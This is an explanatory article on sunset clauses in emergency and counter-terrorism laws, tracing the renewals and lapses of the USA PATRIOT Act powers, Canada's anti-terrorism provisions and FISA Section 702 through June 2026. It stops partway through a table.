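# Sunset clauses in emergency and security laws: how often expiry dates end the powers

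## What a sunset clause does and what can happen at the deadline

A sunset clause ends a law, or certain powers within it, on a stated date unless the legislature acts to keep them. Most statutes have no expiry date and stay in force until a later statute repeals them. Legislatures have put sunset clauses on tax cuts and routine regulations, but the best-known examples are in emergency and security laws. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia included them in counter-terrorism laws after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many countries included them in their COVID-19 laws in 2020.

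Emergency bills tend to pass quickly and with little information. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) notes that Britain's Coronavirus Bill became law in about four days and that its Scottish counterpart went through every stage in one. An expiry date commits the legislature to review the powers once it knows more. The powers do not necessarily end then, and whether they do depends partly on what counts as ending.

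Prospect's short history *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) dates the appearance of sunset clauses in English statutes to 1500 at the latest. The best-known early American case is the Sedition Act of 14 July 1798, in which the U.S. Congress made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, punishable by up to two years in prison. Section 4 kept the act in force until 3 March 1801 "and no longer". That was the last day of John Adams's presidency, so his successor would not inherit the act, and it did expire that day. Congress also gave the Alien Friends Act, on the deportation of foreigners, a two-year life, and that act expired too. The Alien Enemies Act, from the same summer, had no end date, and Congress was still amending it in 1918. The name "sunset" came into use in the 1970s, when American states began to set closing dates for agencies and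 to review each agency before its date arrived.

### Who has to act

Compared with a permanent law, a sunset clause shifts the burden of assembling votes from the people who want to end a power to those who want to keep it. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) describes this as replacing a presumption of continuance with a presumption of discontinuance. The shift matters a good deal because legislatures find it easier to do nothing than to act, and under a sunset clause, doing nothing ends the power.

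In the United States the trade also changes how many votes each side needs. Suppose all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote. To end a permanent power that the president wants to keep, Congress must pass a repeal and then override the veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber: 290 representatives and 67 senators. To end a temporary power, opponents only have to stop the renewal bill, and they can do that in either chamber. A majority of one chamber is enough, 218 votes in the House or 51 in the Senate, and the president has nothing to veto. In practice the Senate figure is lower still, because most bills there need sixty votes to close debate, so 41 senators can block a renewal that everyone else in Congress supports. (Lauenroth gives the number as forty, which is one too few.)

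Congress could once avoid a veto by writing into a statute a right to cancel the power later by its own vote. The Supreme Court struck down that practice in 1983, in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*. Since then, Congress has needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end such a power over the president's veto. In 2020 both chambers passed a resolution to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran that Congress had not authorized, and President Trump vetoed it that May.

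Lauenroth argues that an expiry date helps Congress amend a power as well as end it. His example is the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, the permanent statute that presidents have cited for two decades of operations against terrorist groups. If it had carried an expiry date, a majority could have renewed it and added a sentence excluding any action inside Iran. The president cannot strike out one sentence of a bill, so he would have had to accept the restriction or lose the whole authority.

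The arithmetic is right, but the argument makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that Congress votes on the renewal as a separate bill. In December 2023 Congress extended Section 702, a power to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, as part of the annual defense authorization act, so members could vote against the renewal only by voting against the defense bill too. The second is that the majority would let the power lapse. A president who thinks Congress fears a lapse more than he does can veto the restricted bill and wait for one with fewer restrictions.

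In Canada and the United Kingdom, which have no presidential veto, a simple majority can repeal any law once a repeal bill reaches a vote, but governments mostly control which bills do. An expiry date takes away some of that control because a government that wants to keep the power has to bring it back to parliament by then.

### Four ways to write the clause

The simplest sunset clause sets a calendar date. Section 224 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, provided that most of the act's new surveillance powers "shall cease to have effect on December 31, 2005". It contained no extension procedure and needed none, since Congress can always pass another statute. Molloy and colleagues complain that the drafting is almost unreadable, because the section lists the eleven provisions that do not expire and leaves readers to work out the sixteen that do.

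Canada's sunset clause included a procedure for extension. The Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 created preventive arrest and investigative hearings, in which a judge can compel a person to answer questions about terrorism. Under section 83.32 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2003), both powers would "cease to apply at the end of the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament" after 31 December 2006 unless the two houses passed a resolution extending them. The cabinet wrote the text of the resolution. Members could debate it but not amend it, and the Speaker had to call the vote as soon as debate ended. Each extension could last up to five years, with no limit on the number of extensions. A government could therefore renew the powers with a single vote in each house, and members who wanted to keep the powers but add a safeguard could not do so through the resolution.

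Molloy and colleagues also object to the "fifteenth sitting day", and ask how an outsider is supposed to calculate it. The section defined a sitting day as one on which both houses sit, but the date still depended on the parliamentary calendar. It fell around the end of February 2007. The drafters seem to have accepted the objection, since the clause in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2019) sets the deadline at five years after royal assent.

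In the United Kingdom the usual instrument is a continuation order, a short order that a minister makes after each house has approved a draft. The Terrorism Act 2006 raised the longest period for which police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge from 14 days to 28. Section 25, *Expiry or renewal of extended maximum detention period*, returns the limit to 14 days once a year has passed since the longer limit began, unless a minister makes an order suspending the section. Each order can last up to a year, and according to the explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006*, ministers can use the power more than once.

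A review clause requires lawmakers to re-examine a law but sets no end date. Canada's *Anti-terrorism Act* (2001) put an expiry date on two powers and left its other provisions permanent. Section 145 required only that a parliamentary committee begin "a comprehensive review of the provisions and operation of this Act" within three years and report within a further year, or later with Parliament's permission. *Better Late Than Never*, published by the Institute for Research on Public Policy (IRPP), a Canadian think tank, explains this requirement as an acknowledgement that Parliament had drafted a permanent law in haste. According to IRPP's *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law*, the committees' reports were "delayed by years". The permanent provisions stayed in force during the delay, and would have stayed in force even if no committee had met.

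The late review became an argument for extending the two temporary powers. In the Commons debate of 26 February 2007, reproduced on openparliament.ca, a supporter of extension argued that the government needed three more years to receive the committees' final reports and respond to them. The same speaker warned that the powers would "expire by default" without the motion.

### What can happen at the deadline

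An *unchanged renewal* moves the expiry date and changes nothing else. The only operative section of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 109–160* (2005) replaces "December 31, 2005" in the PATRIOT Act with "February 3, 2006". (The law's title gives July 1, 2006, a later date than the text.) A *reform renewal* moves the date and also narrows the power or adds safeguards, as in Lauenroth's example of the clause about Iran.

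A legislature can also repeal the sunset clause, so that the power is *made permanent*. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 109-174*, from 2005, contains the sentence "Section 224 of the USA PATRIOT ACT is repealed." Section 224 was the sunset clause, so repealing it would have kept the surveillance powers indefinitely, although a hurried reader might think the bill ended them.

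Sometimes *another law replaces* a temporary power. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 allowed ministers to place terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts. According to Prospect, Parliament renewed the act every year until December 2011, then repealed it and set up a successor system through the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act. Someone who checked only whether the 2005 act was still in force would record the power as ended, even though ministers could still restrict suspects under the new act.

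If the date passes with no renewal, the power lapses, and a lapse can turn out in two ways. In Canada the cabinet's resolution, which the Government of Canada's *Order Establishing the Text of a Resolution Providing for the Extension* sets out, asked for three years. The Commons defeated it on 27 February 2007 and the two powers expired on 1 March. They are back in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2013), with a new expiry date and a duty of committee review, which makes this a case of *lapse then revival*. The Sedition Act is a case of *lasting expiry*, a lapse after which the legislature neither revives the power nor replaces it with an equivalent. (The wartime Sedition Act of 1918 was a new law, 117 years later.)

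On the day a power expires, no one can tell whether the expiry will last. The Canadian powers seemed to have expired for good for six years before they were revived. A single power can also have several outcomes in turn. By early February 2006, Congress had already moved the PATRIOT Act's expiry date twice, the second time to March 10. Counting deadlines therefore gives more renewals than counting powers, even for the same laws.

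### Why "not renewed" does not mean "ended"

A power may remain usable for a time after it lapses, because many sunset clauses come with a carry-over clause, which lets operations begun before the expiry date continue after it. Section 224(b) of the PATRIOT Act, a broad example, kept the expiring powers available for any foreign intelligence investigation that had begun before the date, and for any "offense or potential offense" that had begun or occurred before it. Investigators could therefore have kept using the powers in a foreign intelligence investigation opened in 2004 for as long as it stayed open. The meaning of "potential offense" is less clear. *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*, a 2006 analysis by the Congressional Research Service, concludes that the phrase probably covers conduct from before the deadline that investigators recognized as criminal only afterwards.

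Other legislatures allowed less to continue after expiry. Section 83.33 of Canada's Criminal Code, in the text from the Government of Canada (2003), allowed an investigative hearing to finish only if a judge had already begun to hear the application for it. On the day the power of preventive arrest lapsed, police had to release anyone held under it whom they had not yet brought before a judge. The British limit on detention applied even to people already in custody. If it fell back to 14 days while a suspect was on day 20, the police had to release that person at once, even if a judge had authorized a longer detention.

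The effect of a lapse also depends on which law applies if no renewal passes. In the British case, Parliament wrote a fallback limit of 14 days into the section. Under the PATRIOT Act, the older law would have revived automatically, and it already allowed much of what some of the new powers did. Section 201 of the act added terrorism offences to the list of crimes for which a court may approve a wiretap. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials testified that investigators had used it on four occasions, in two cases. One case concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who tried to buy hand grenades to bomb abortion clinics, and explosives offences were already on the permanent list. Critics could fairly say that losing section 201 would have hindered investigators little, but by the same reasoning its expiry would also have done little for anyone worried about wiretaps.

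A lapse can also have side effects, because amendments expire along with the section they amend. In 2002, Congress added two more crimes, bombing public places and financing terrorism, to the same wiretap list to carry out treaty obligations. Those additions would apparently have expired with section 201, although little in the record suggests that Congress meant them to be temporary. Some of the expiring sections also protected the public. Section 223 of the PATRIOT Act, which dealt with civil liability and discipline for officials who violated people's privacy, had the same expiry date as the surveillance powers.

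## United States: the USA PATRIOT Act expiry dates, 2001 to 2020

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. The House had passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. The administration wanted the new surveillance powers to be permanent, and the Senate's bill had no expiry date, but the House Judiciary Committee wanted the powers to end after two years. The two chambers compromised on four years and set sixteen provisions to expire on 31 December 2005.

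Some of the sixteen provisions changed ordinary criminal procedure. They let investigators seize voicemail with a search warrant instead of a wiretap order, use one court's warrant for electronic evidence anywhere in the country, and pass the results of criminal wiretaps to intelligence agencies. Others changed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), under which a special court hears the government's requests in secret. Section 218, for example, let officials certify that foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, instead of "the purpose", as the law had previously required.

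According to the Congressional Research Service, the expiring sections mostly let the authorities act faster and with fewer approvals, at some risk to the privacy of innocent people. Some permanent sections did the same. Section 213, for example, which allows police to search a home and notify the occupant later, had no expiry date, although it became one of the most criticized parts of the act.

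### Business records, roving wiretaps and the lone wolf

Three powers stayed temporary long after the others. The first was section 215, on business records. According to Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, FISA had previously covered only the records of transport carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. The government also needed "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible thing" held by anyone, and required the government only to specify that the material was for a foreign intelligence, terrorism or espionage investigation. Librarians objected so strongly that people called it the library provision, though its original text did not mention libraries.

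Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps under FISA. Previously, a FISA order named the place or facility under surveillance and the company that had to help, so investigators might need a new order if the target switched phones. Section 206 let the court direct unnamed companies to assist if it found that the target's actions might prevent the government from identifying those companies in advance. Criminal investigators had been able to obtain roving wiretaps since 1986, but their orders had to identify the target, while a FISA order could give only a description.

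Congress added the "lone wolf" power in December 2004 and tied it to the PATRIOT Act's expiry date. The power grew out of the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, a French national whom the FBI detained in August 2001 on an immigration charge while it suspected him of planning an attack with airliners. Agents wanted to search his laptop, but the FBI concluded that it could not show he was acting for a foreign power, which FISA required. The 2004 provision removed that requirement for foreigners engaged in international terrorism. Critics argued that the FBI could have lawfully searched the laptop without the new power, under FISA or with an ordinary criminal warrant. In a September 2009 letter cited by Liu, the Justice Department acknowledged that investigators had not yet used the lone wolf power.

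### The renewal of 2006

In the summer of 2005 the House and the Senate each passed a bill to make most of the expiring provisions permanent. Both bills also amended section 215 (Congressional Research Service 2005). Negotiators agreed on a common text, which the House approved on 14 December by 251 to 174. Two days later the Senate voted 52 to 47 to close debate, eight votes short of the sixty needed. That morning the *New York Times* had revealed that the president had authorized wiretaps without FISA orders, and several senators cited the story.

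On 21 December, ten days before the deadline, the Senate agreed to extend the powers for six months, to 1 July 2006. The House cut the extension to five weeks but did not change the bill's title, so the law's title and text give different dates. A second short extension moved the deadline to 10 March. After a few more concessions, the Senate approved the long renewal by 89 to 10 on 2 March. Bush signed it on 9 March, a day before the powers would have expired.

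The renewal made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent. It set a new expiry date of 31 December 2009 for the other two, sections 206 and 215, and for the lone wolf power. It also added safeguards to the two sections. Investigators using a roving wiretap had to tell the court within ten days of starting surveillance at a new place. For business records, the government had to give facts showing "reasonable grounds to believe" that the records were relevant to an investigation, and one of three senior FBI officials had to approve any request for library or medical records.

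Companies that received a section 215 order could now challenge it in court. They could also challenge its secrecy requirement, but only after a year. A senior official could defeat that challenge by certifying that disclosure would endanger national security, and the court had to accept the certificate unless it found bad faith.

The new relevance standard tightened the wording of section 215 but did not prevent the bulk collection of telephone records. In May 2006, less than three months after the renewal, the FISA court accepted the government's argument that practically all domestic telephone records were relevant to terrorism investigations, because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few calls that mattered. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting such records since shortly after the 2001 attacks without using section 215. It now had court orders under that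 section, which the public did not know about.

### Four extensions without changes

Congress extended the three remaining powers four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing them. The first extension, one section of a defence spending act, lasted two months, and the second lasted a year. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved a bill with new safeguards in October 2009, but the full Senate never voted on it.

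In February 2011 House leaders tried to pass another extension under a fast procedure that requires two thirds of those voting. They got 277 votes to 148, seven too few, and passed it six days later by simple majority. That extension lasted only until 27 May. The next ran for four years, to 1 June 2015. President Obama was in France, so he approved it by autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, shortly before midnight on the last day.

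During the debate in May 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the act. As a member of the intelligence committee he knew about the telephone records, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining. An expiry date is supposed to make legislators review how officials have used a power, but most of them voted without understanding this one's largest use.

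### Snowden, the appeals court and the USA FREEDOM Act

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One of the first was an order under section 215 requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The records included the numbers, times and durations of calls but not what people said. In November 2014 a bill to end the bulk collection won 58 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

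On 7 May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that section 215 had never authorized the programme. The judges held that "relevant to an investigation" could not cover everyone's call records on the chance that some might prove useful later. The government argued that Congress had accepted its interpretation by renewing section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The court rejected this argument because the public and many members of Congress had not known of the interpretation. It did not decide whether the programme was also unconstitutional. It also declined to stop the collection immediately, partly because section 215 would expire in a few weeks and Congress was already debating what to do.

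Six days later the House passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 338 to 88. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, preferred to extend the powers unchanged. Both options failed in the Senate early on 23 May. The House bill got 57 of the 60 votes it needed, and a two-month extension lost by 45 to 54. When senators returned on Sunday 31 May, 77 voted to take up the House bill, but Senator Rand Paul refused to let them shorten the debate, and the three powers lapsed at midnight. The Senate passed the House bill on 2 June by 67 to 32, and Obama signed it that night.

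The USA FREEDOM Act ended bulk collection under section 215 after a six-month transition. Each order had to use a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device, to limit what the government received. A state, a zip code or the name of a telephone company was too broad to serve as the only limit.

Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, the government could still obtain call records up to two steps from a target's number in terrorism investigations. In Liu's example, Alice calls Bob, who also calls Charles, and an order for Alice's number could produce the records of both calls. The government had to show reasonable suspicion that her number was associated with a foreign power, or an agent of one, engaged in international terrorism. The act left the rest of section 215 available for "any tangible thing", and it extended section 215 and the roving wiretap and lone wolf powers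 to 15 December 2019.

In June 2018 the NSA announced that, under the narrower telephone programme, telephone companies had sent it some records it had no authority to receive. It said it was deleting three years' worth of records. By March 2019 newspapers were reporting that the agency might abandon the programme.

### The lapse of March 2020

In November 2019 (December, according to Liu), Congress moved the deadline to 15 March 2020 in a stopgap spending act. On 11 March the House passed the USA FREEDOM Reauthorization Act by 278 to 136. The bill would have renewed the three powers to 1 December 2023, according to ProPublica's *USA FREEDOM Reauthorization Act of 2020* (2020). It would also have abolished the telephone programme and barred the use of section 215 to obtain phone location data. Attorney General William Barr supported the bill.

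The EFF (2020), a digital rights group, complained that the House had allowed no floor amendments. Senators from both parties wanted to offer some, and McConnell expected to lose a vote on taking up the House bill without them. On 16 March, the day after the powers expired, the Senate instead passed a 77-day extension with no changes. A senator who supported the House bill referred that day to a "brief lapse" and hoped to restore the powers within the week (Congressional Record, 2020). But the House had already left Washington, and it never passed the extension.

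The Senate returned to the bill in May. An amendment to bar the government from collecting people's web-browsing and search records without a warrant got 59 votes to 37, one short of the 60 it needed, with four senators absent. Free Press' *Patriot Act Reauthorization Bill Passes the Senate with Some New Privacy Safeguards* (2020) reported that the only successful amendment expanded the role of outside advisers who argue before the FISA court. The Senate passed the amended bill on 14 May by 80 votes to 16.

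Because the text had changed, the House had to vote again, and President Trump was now threatening a veto. The Washington Times (2020) reported that he was angry that officials had used FISA against his 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general had found serious errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former campaign adviser. Those wiretaps were authorized under permanent parts of FISA, which did not need renewal. But the renewal bill gave the president a chance to demand changes to the rest of the statute, or to punish the agencies.

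The Justice Department also opposed the amended bill, and House Republicans withdrew their support. Some progressive Democrats turned against it after negotiations over a House version of the browsing amendment broke down. On 27 May the House voted 228 to 189 to take up the Senate's amendments, according to House Rules Committee Democrats' *Senate Amendments to H.R. 6172* (2020). Members usually follow their party on procedural votes like this one, so the count overstates support for the bill. Democratic leaders called off the final vote and asked the Senate to negotiate a common text. The Senate took no further action, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

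In March the bill passed the House with just over two thirds of the votes cast, which would have been enough to override a veto if nobody had changed sides. Both chambers passed a renewal by large majorities. The powers still expired, without opponents having to win a vote to end them, because the House and the Senate did not agree on one text that the president would sign.

The three powers that Congress never made permanent reached ten deadlines. Congress renewed them before eight of the deadlines and a day after another, but has not renewed them since the last. Seven of the nine renewals changed only the expiry date. Of the seventeen provisions that once had an expiry date, including the lone wolf power, fourteen became permanent and three lapsed, two of them after eighteen years instead of the four originally set.

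| Deadline | Provisions | Votes on the measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | All 16 and lone wolf | No recorded votes | Unchanged renewal to 3 February 2006 |
| 3 February 2006 | All 16 and lone wolf | House: voice vote; Senate: 95–1 | Unchanged renewal to 10 March 2006 |
| 10 March 2006 | All 16 and lone wolf | House: 251–174; Senate: 89–10 | 14 made permanent; reform renewal of the rest to 31 December 2009 |
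| 31 December 2009 | 206, 215, lone wolf | House: 395–34; Senate: 88–10 (defence spending act) | Unchanged renewal to 28 February 2010 |
| 28 February 2010 | 206, 215, lone wolf | House: 315–97; Senate: voice vote | Unchanged renewal to 28 February 2011 |
| 28 February 2011 | 206, 215, lone wolf | House: 279–143; Senate: 86–12 | Unchanged renewal to 27 May 2011 |
| 27 May 2011 | 206, 215, lone wolf | House: 250–153; Senate: 72–23 | Unchanged renewal to 1 June 2015 |
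| 1 June 2015 | 206, 215, lone wolf | House: 338–88; Senate: 67–32 | Lapse, then reform renewal on 2 June to 15 December 2019 |
| 15 December 2019 | 206, 215, lone wolf | House: 231–192; Senate: 74–20 (stopgap spending act) | Unchanged renewal to 15 March 2020 |
| 15 March 2020 | 206, 215, lone wolf | House: 278–136; Senate: 80–16 (different texts) | Lapse |

### What the FBI could still do

For new investigations, the law on business records and roving wiretaps went back to its wording of 25 October 2001, the day before Bush signed the PATRIOT Act. Under FISA, the FBI could again obtain records only from the original four kinds of business, and only with specific facts about the person concerned. A FISA court could no longer order unnamed companies to help with a wiretap. The telephone programme also lost its legal basis, because it was part of section 215.

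The expired powers remained available for investigations and offences that began before 15 March 2020, because none of the renewals had changed the carry-over clause of 2001. In Liu's example, a foreigner who had engaged in international terrorism before the expiry date could still count as a lone wolf in an application filed after it. An investigation of a terrorist group or a foreign spy service can stay open for decades. The FBI may therefore be able to use the expired powers against a suspect it discovered after 2020, if it treats that person as part of such an investigation.

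The FBI also had alternatives that never expired. National security letters allow it to demand certain telephone, bank and credit records without going to a court. The Justice Department (2026) told Congress that the FBI made about 29,200 such requests in 2025. In the same year the government filed three applications for business records under FISA, all of which the court approved. These numbers cannot show how much work moved from the business records power to the letters, since the FBI relied heavily on the letters before the lapse too. But they suggest that the FBI can run its investigations with very little use of the business records power.

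All three applications used a specific selection term, as the 2015 version of section 215 required. The 1998 wording that now governs new cases does not require one, so the government probably filed at least some of the three under the carry-over clause, more than five years after the power expired.

Criminal investigators kept their own roving wiretaps but rarely used them. The law firm ZwillGen counted 16 among the 3,576 criminal wiretap orders of 2013. Losing the lone wolf power probably affected the FBI least, because the power went unused for at least its first five years. A separate, permanent part of FISA still covers foreigners involved in the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, like the lone wolf power, does not require a link to a foreign power.

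Congress has not revived section 215. The Justice Department's report of 29 April 2026 describes it as still expired, and there is no sign that Congress has restored the other two powers. Congress had chances to do so when it renewed Section 702, the separate power over foreigners' communications, in December 2023 and April 2024. The lapse has now lasted slightly longer than the six years Canada took to revive its powers. H.R. 7901, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would limit section 215 further by putting an expiry date on its carry-over clause.

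## United States: Section 702 foreign surveillance, 2007 to 2026

Section 702 of FISA expired on 12 June 2026, six years after the last temporary PATRIOT Act powers lapsed, but the agencies using it kept collecting messages. The section lets them obtain the calls, emails and other communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each person. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

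### How the collection and the searches work

For ordinary FISA surveillance, a judge must find probable cause that a particular target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the FISA court reviews the rules for surveillance rather than individual targets. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching their communications. If the rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, the court approves them for up to a year. The government then issues directives requiring companies to hand over the communications of the targets the agencies have picked.

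Every target must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad, but foreigners also write to Americans. If a target in Vienna emails a colleague in Ohio, the agencies collect the email, including anything the colleague wrote. Officials call this incidental collection. The FBI can later search the stored messages for the colleague's name or email address. An FBI supervisor or attorney must approve the search, and the agent must record the reason, but no judge is involved.

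The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' information in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme who testified to Congress in January, warned that the FBI had failed to track all of its searches and that the true number may be much higher. In the past, the FBI has searched for information on participants in the racial justice protests of 2020 and the Capitol riot of 2021, and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

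Critics want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches Section 702 data for Americans' communications. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because taxpayers send their returns to the government themselves. Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, objected to a warrant requirement on more practical grounds, saying that agents usually run these searches early in an investigation, before they could show a judge probable cause.

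The FISA court has ruled several times that these searches do not require a warrant. In February 2025 a federal district court held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that they normally require one. It was the first court to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The judge still admitted the evidence because the agents had believed in good faith that they were acting lawfully, and the case went to appeal.

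### The Protect America Act and the first renewals

After the *New York Times* exposed President Bush's wiretaps without FISA orders, his administration asked the FISA court to approve them. In January 2007 the court allowed the government to choose the targets itself, but in May it reversed that decision and required the government to seek approval for each target. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed the Protect America Act, which was to expire after 180 days. The Act let the Attorney General authorize surveillance of people abroad for up to a year. The court had to accept the government's procedures for excluding purely domestic messages unless the government's judgement was "clearly erroneous".

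Congress extended the act by 15 days, then let it lapse in February 2008 because the House and the Senate disagreed over whether to protect telephone companies from lawsuits about the earlier wiretaps. A carry-over clause kept existing authorizations in force until their own expiry dates. When a company refused to obey a directive issued before the lapse, the FISA court ruled that the directive was still valid and that the court could enforce it.

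Congress replaced the act in July 2008, before any year-long authorization could have run out. The new law, the FISA Amendments Act, created Section 702 and its system of yearly certifications, set both to expire at the end of 2012, and included a similar carry-over clause.

In December 2012 Congress moved the expiry date to the end of 2017 and changed nothing else. Less than six months later, the public learned from Snowden's documents how the NSA used Section 702. Congress took longer over the next renewal. It first extended the deadline by 19 days in a stopgap spending act, then passed a renewal in January 2018 that ran to the end of 2023.

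The 2018 renewal required formal rules for searches. It also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of a search for an American in some criminal investigations unrelated to national security. Congress generally barred "abouts" collection, in which the NSA gathered messages that mentioned a target but were neither to nor from one. The NSA had stopped this collection in 2017, and the government could resume it only with the FISA court's approval and after giving congressional committees thirty days' notice.

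### The two-year renewal of April 2024

The defence authorization act of December 2023 moved the deadline to 19 April 2024. On 10 April Donald Trump, then a candidate, posted "Kill FISA" and wrote that officials had used the law to spy on his campaign. House leaders cut their planned renewal from five years to two to win over Republican sceptics. An amendment to require warrants for searches of Americans' data failed on a 212 to 212 tie. The Senate passed the bill just after the midnight deadline and President Biden signed it the same day, so Section 702 lapsed for a few hours.

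Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, counts 56 reforms in the 2024 law. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the main ones. The law wrote the FBI's internal approval requirements into statute and allowed only the deputy director to approve a search for a politician or a journalist. It also banned most searches meant solely to find evidence of a crime and ended the exception that would have let "abouts" collection resume.

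The same law widened the power. It let the government send directives to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Goitein told Congress that the new definition of a provider covered a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations. The law also let the government collect information about the international drug trade and search the database to vet foreigners travelling to the United States. The 2024 law counts as a reform renewal because it added safeguards, but it would count as an expansion if judged only by its effect on providers.

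### Two failed bills in one night

The two-year term ran out on 20 April 2026. By then Trump was president again and wanted an 18-month extension with no changes. Jordan had argued for a warrant requirement a year earlier, but he supported the request, citing the 2024 reforms and the military operation in Iran.

Shortly before midnight on 16 April, House leaders offered a five-year renewal to Republicans who wanted more privacy protection. According to Newsmax's *Senate Passes Short-Term FISA Renewal After Longer Renewal Collapsed in House* (2026), the 14-page text let only FBI attorneys approve searches for information about Americans. Democrats complained that nobody had consulted them. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, later argued that the text would have let the government deliberately target Americans, which Section 702 has always forbidden.

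The House rejected the five-year plan. About 20 Republicans then joined most Democrats to stop the 18-month bill from reaching a vote. After two in the morning, members agreed without a recorded vote to extend Section 702 to 30 April. The Senate passed the extension that day and Trump signed it on 18 April.

On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against. According to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026), FBI attorneys would have to approve searches for Americans, agents would have to send a written justification for each search to the Director of National Intelligence's office, and deliberate misuse could bring up to five years in prison. The bill did not require a warrant for these searches. To win Republican votes, Speaker Mike Johnson had attached a ban on a central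 bank digital dollar, although the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had repeatedly told reporters that the Senate would not accept it.

The next day the Senate sent back a six-week extension instead, and the House approved it by 261 to 111. The new deadline was 12 June.

### Pulte and the warrant dispute in June

During those six weeks, senators from both parties negotiated another three-year renewal. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, considered its safeguards stronger than those in the House bill. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency and had no known experience in national security. He had used his post to refer several of Trump's opponents, including Senator Adam Schiff, for prosecution over their mortgages. Democrats refused to extend Section 702 unless Trump withdrew him.

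Early on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill meant to carry the renewal. The Washington Examiner's *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up* (2026) reported that every Democrat except John Fetterman voted no, along with seven Republicans, including Rand Paul, Josh Hawley and Mike Lee. The Republicans objected for a different reason than the Democrats, and Lee wrote that the Senate would pass the bill if its sponsors added a warrant requirement.

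The bill needed more Democratic votes to pass. Even if all seven Republicans had voted yes, it would have had 54 votes, enough to take it up but six short of the sixty needed to close debate. The Democrats' leading negotiators had been ready to support a renewal without a warrant requirement until Trump chose Pulte. The vote is therefore not proof that a renewal must include a warrant requirement to pass, although Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against warrantless surveillance, treats it as such in *Senate Stops Warrantless Section 702 Reauthorization* (2026).

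House leaders made a last attempt on 10 June with a bill to extend the section to 2 July, using a fast procedure that requires two thirds of those voting. In the debate (Congressional Record, 2026), Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, accused Democrats of letting personalities decide the matter. He pointed out that the Director of National Intelligence has no authority to search Section 702 data. Himes answered that Congress had been "on the verge of a great deal" before the appointment.

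Others talked mainly about warrants. Thomas Massie, a Republican, read out Jordan's past arguments for a warrant requirement and said he still agreed with them. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, predicted that such a requirement would pass if leaders allowed a vote. Jordan replied that the House had voted on adding one in 2024 and had fallen one vote short. As a further reason, Raskin said that Democrats had twice agreed to more time and Johnson had never used it to negotiate with them.

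On 11 June the House defeated the extension by 198 to 218, with 19 Republicans among the opponents. It needed 278 of the 416 votes cast. Six weeks earlier a longer extension, also without a warrant requirement, had won 261 votes. Impatience with Johnson may explain some of the lost support, but the main change since then was Pulte's appointment. The warrant dispute had kept Congress from agreeing on a long renewal in April, so the section depended on short ones.

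After the vote, Trump nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as the permanent director. Himes welcomed the choice and told the Associated Press that "lots of pain might have been avoided" if Trump had made it a week earlier. Congress was about to recess, and Section 702 expired the next day.

By then Section 702 had reached eight expiry dates since 2008. Congress renewed it before six of them and hours after a seventh, and five of those seven renewals changed only the expiry date.

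| Deadline | Law that Congress used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2008 (Protect America Act) | Separate act | Unchanged renewal to 16 February 2008 |
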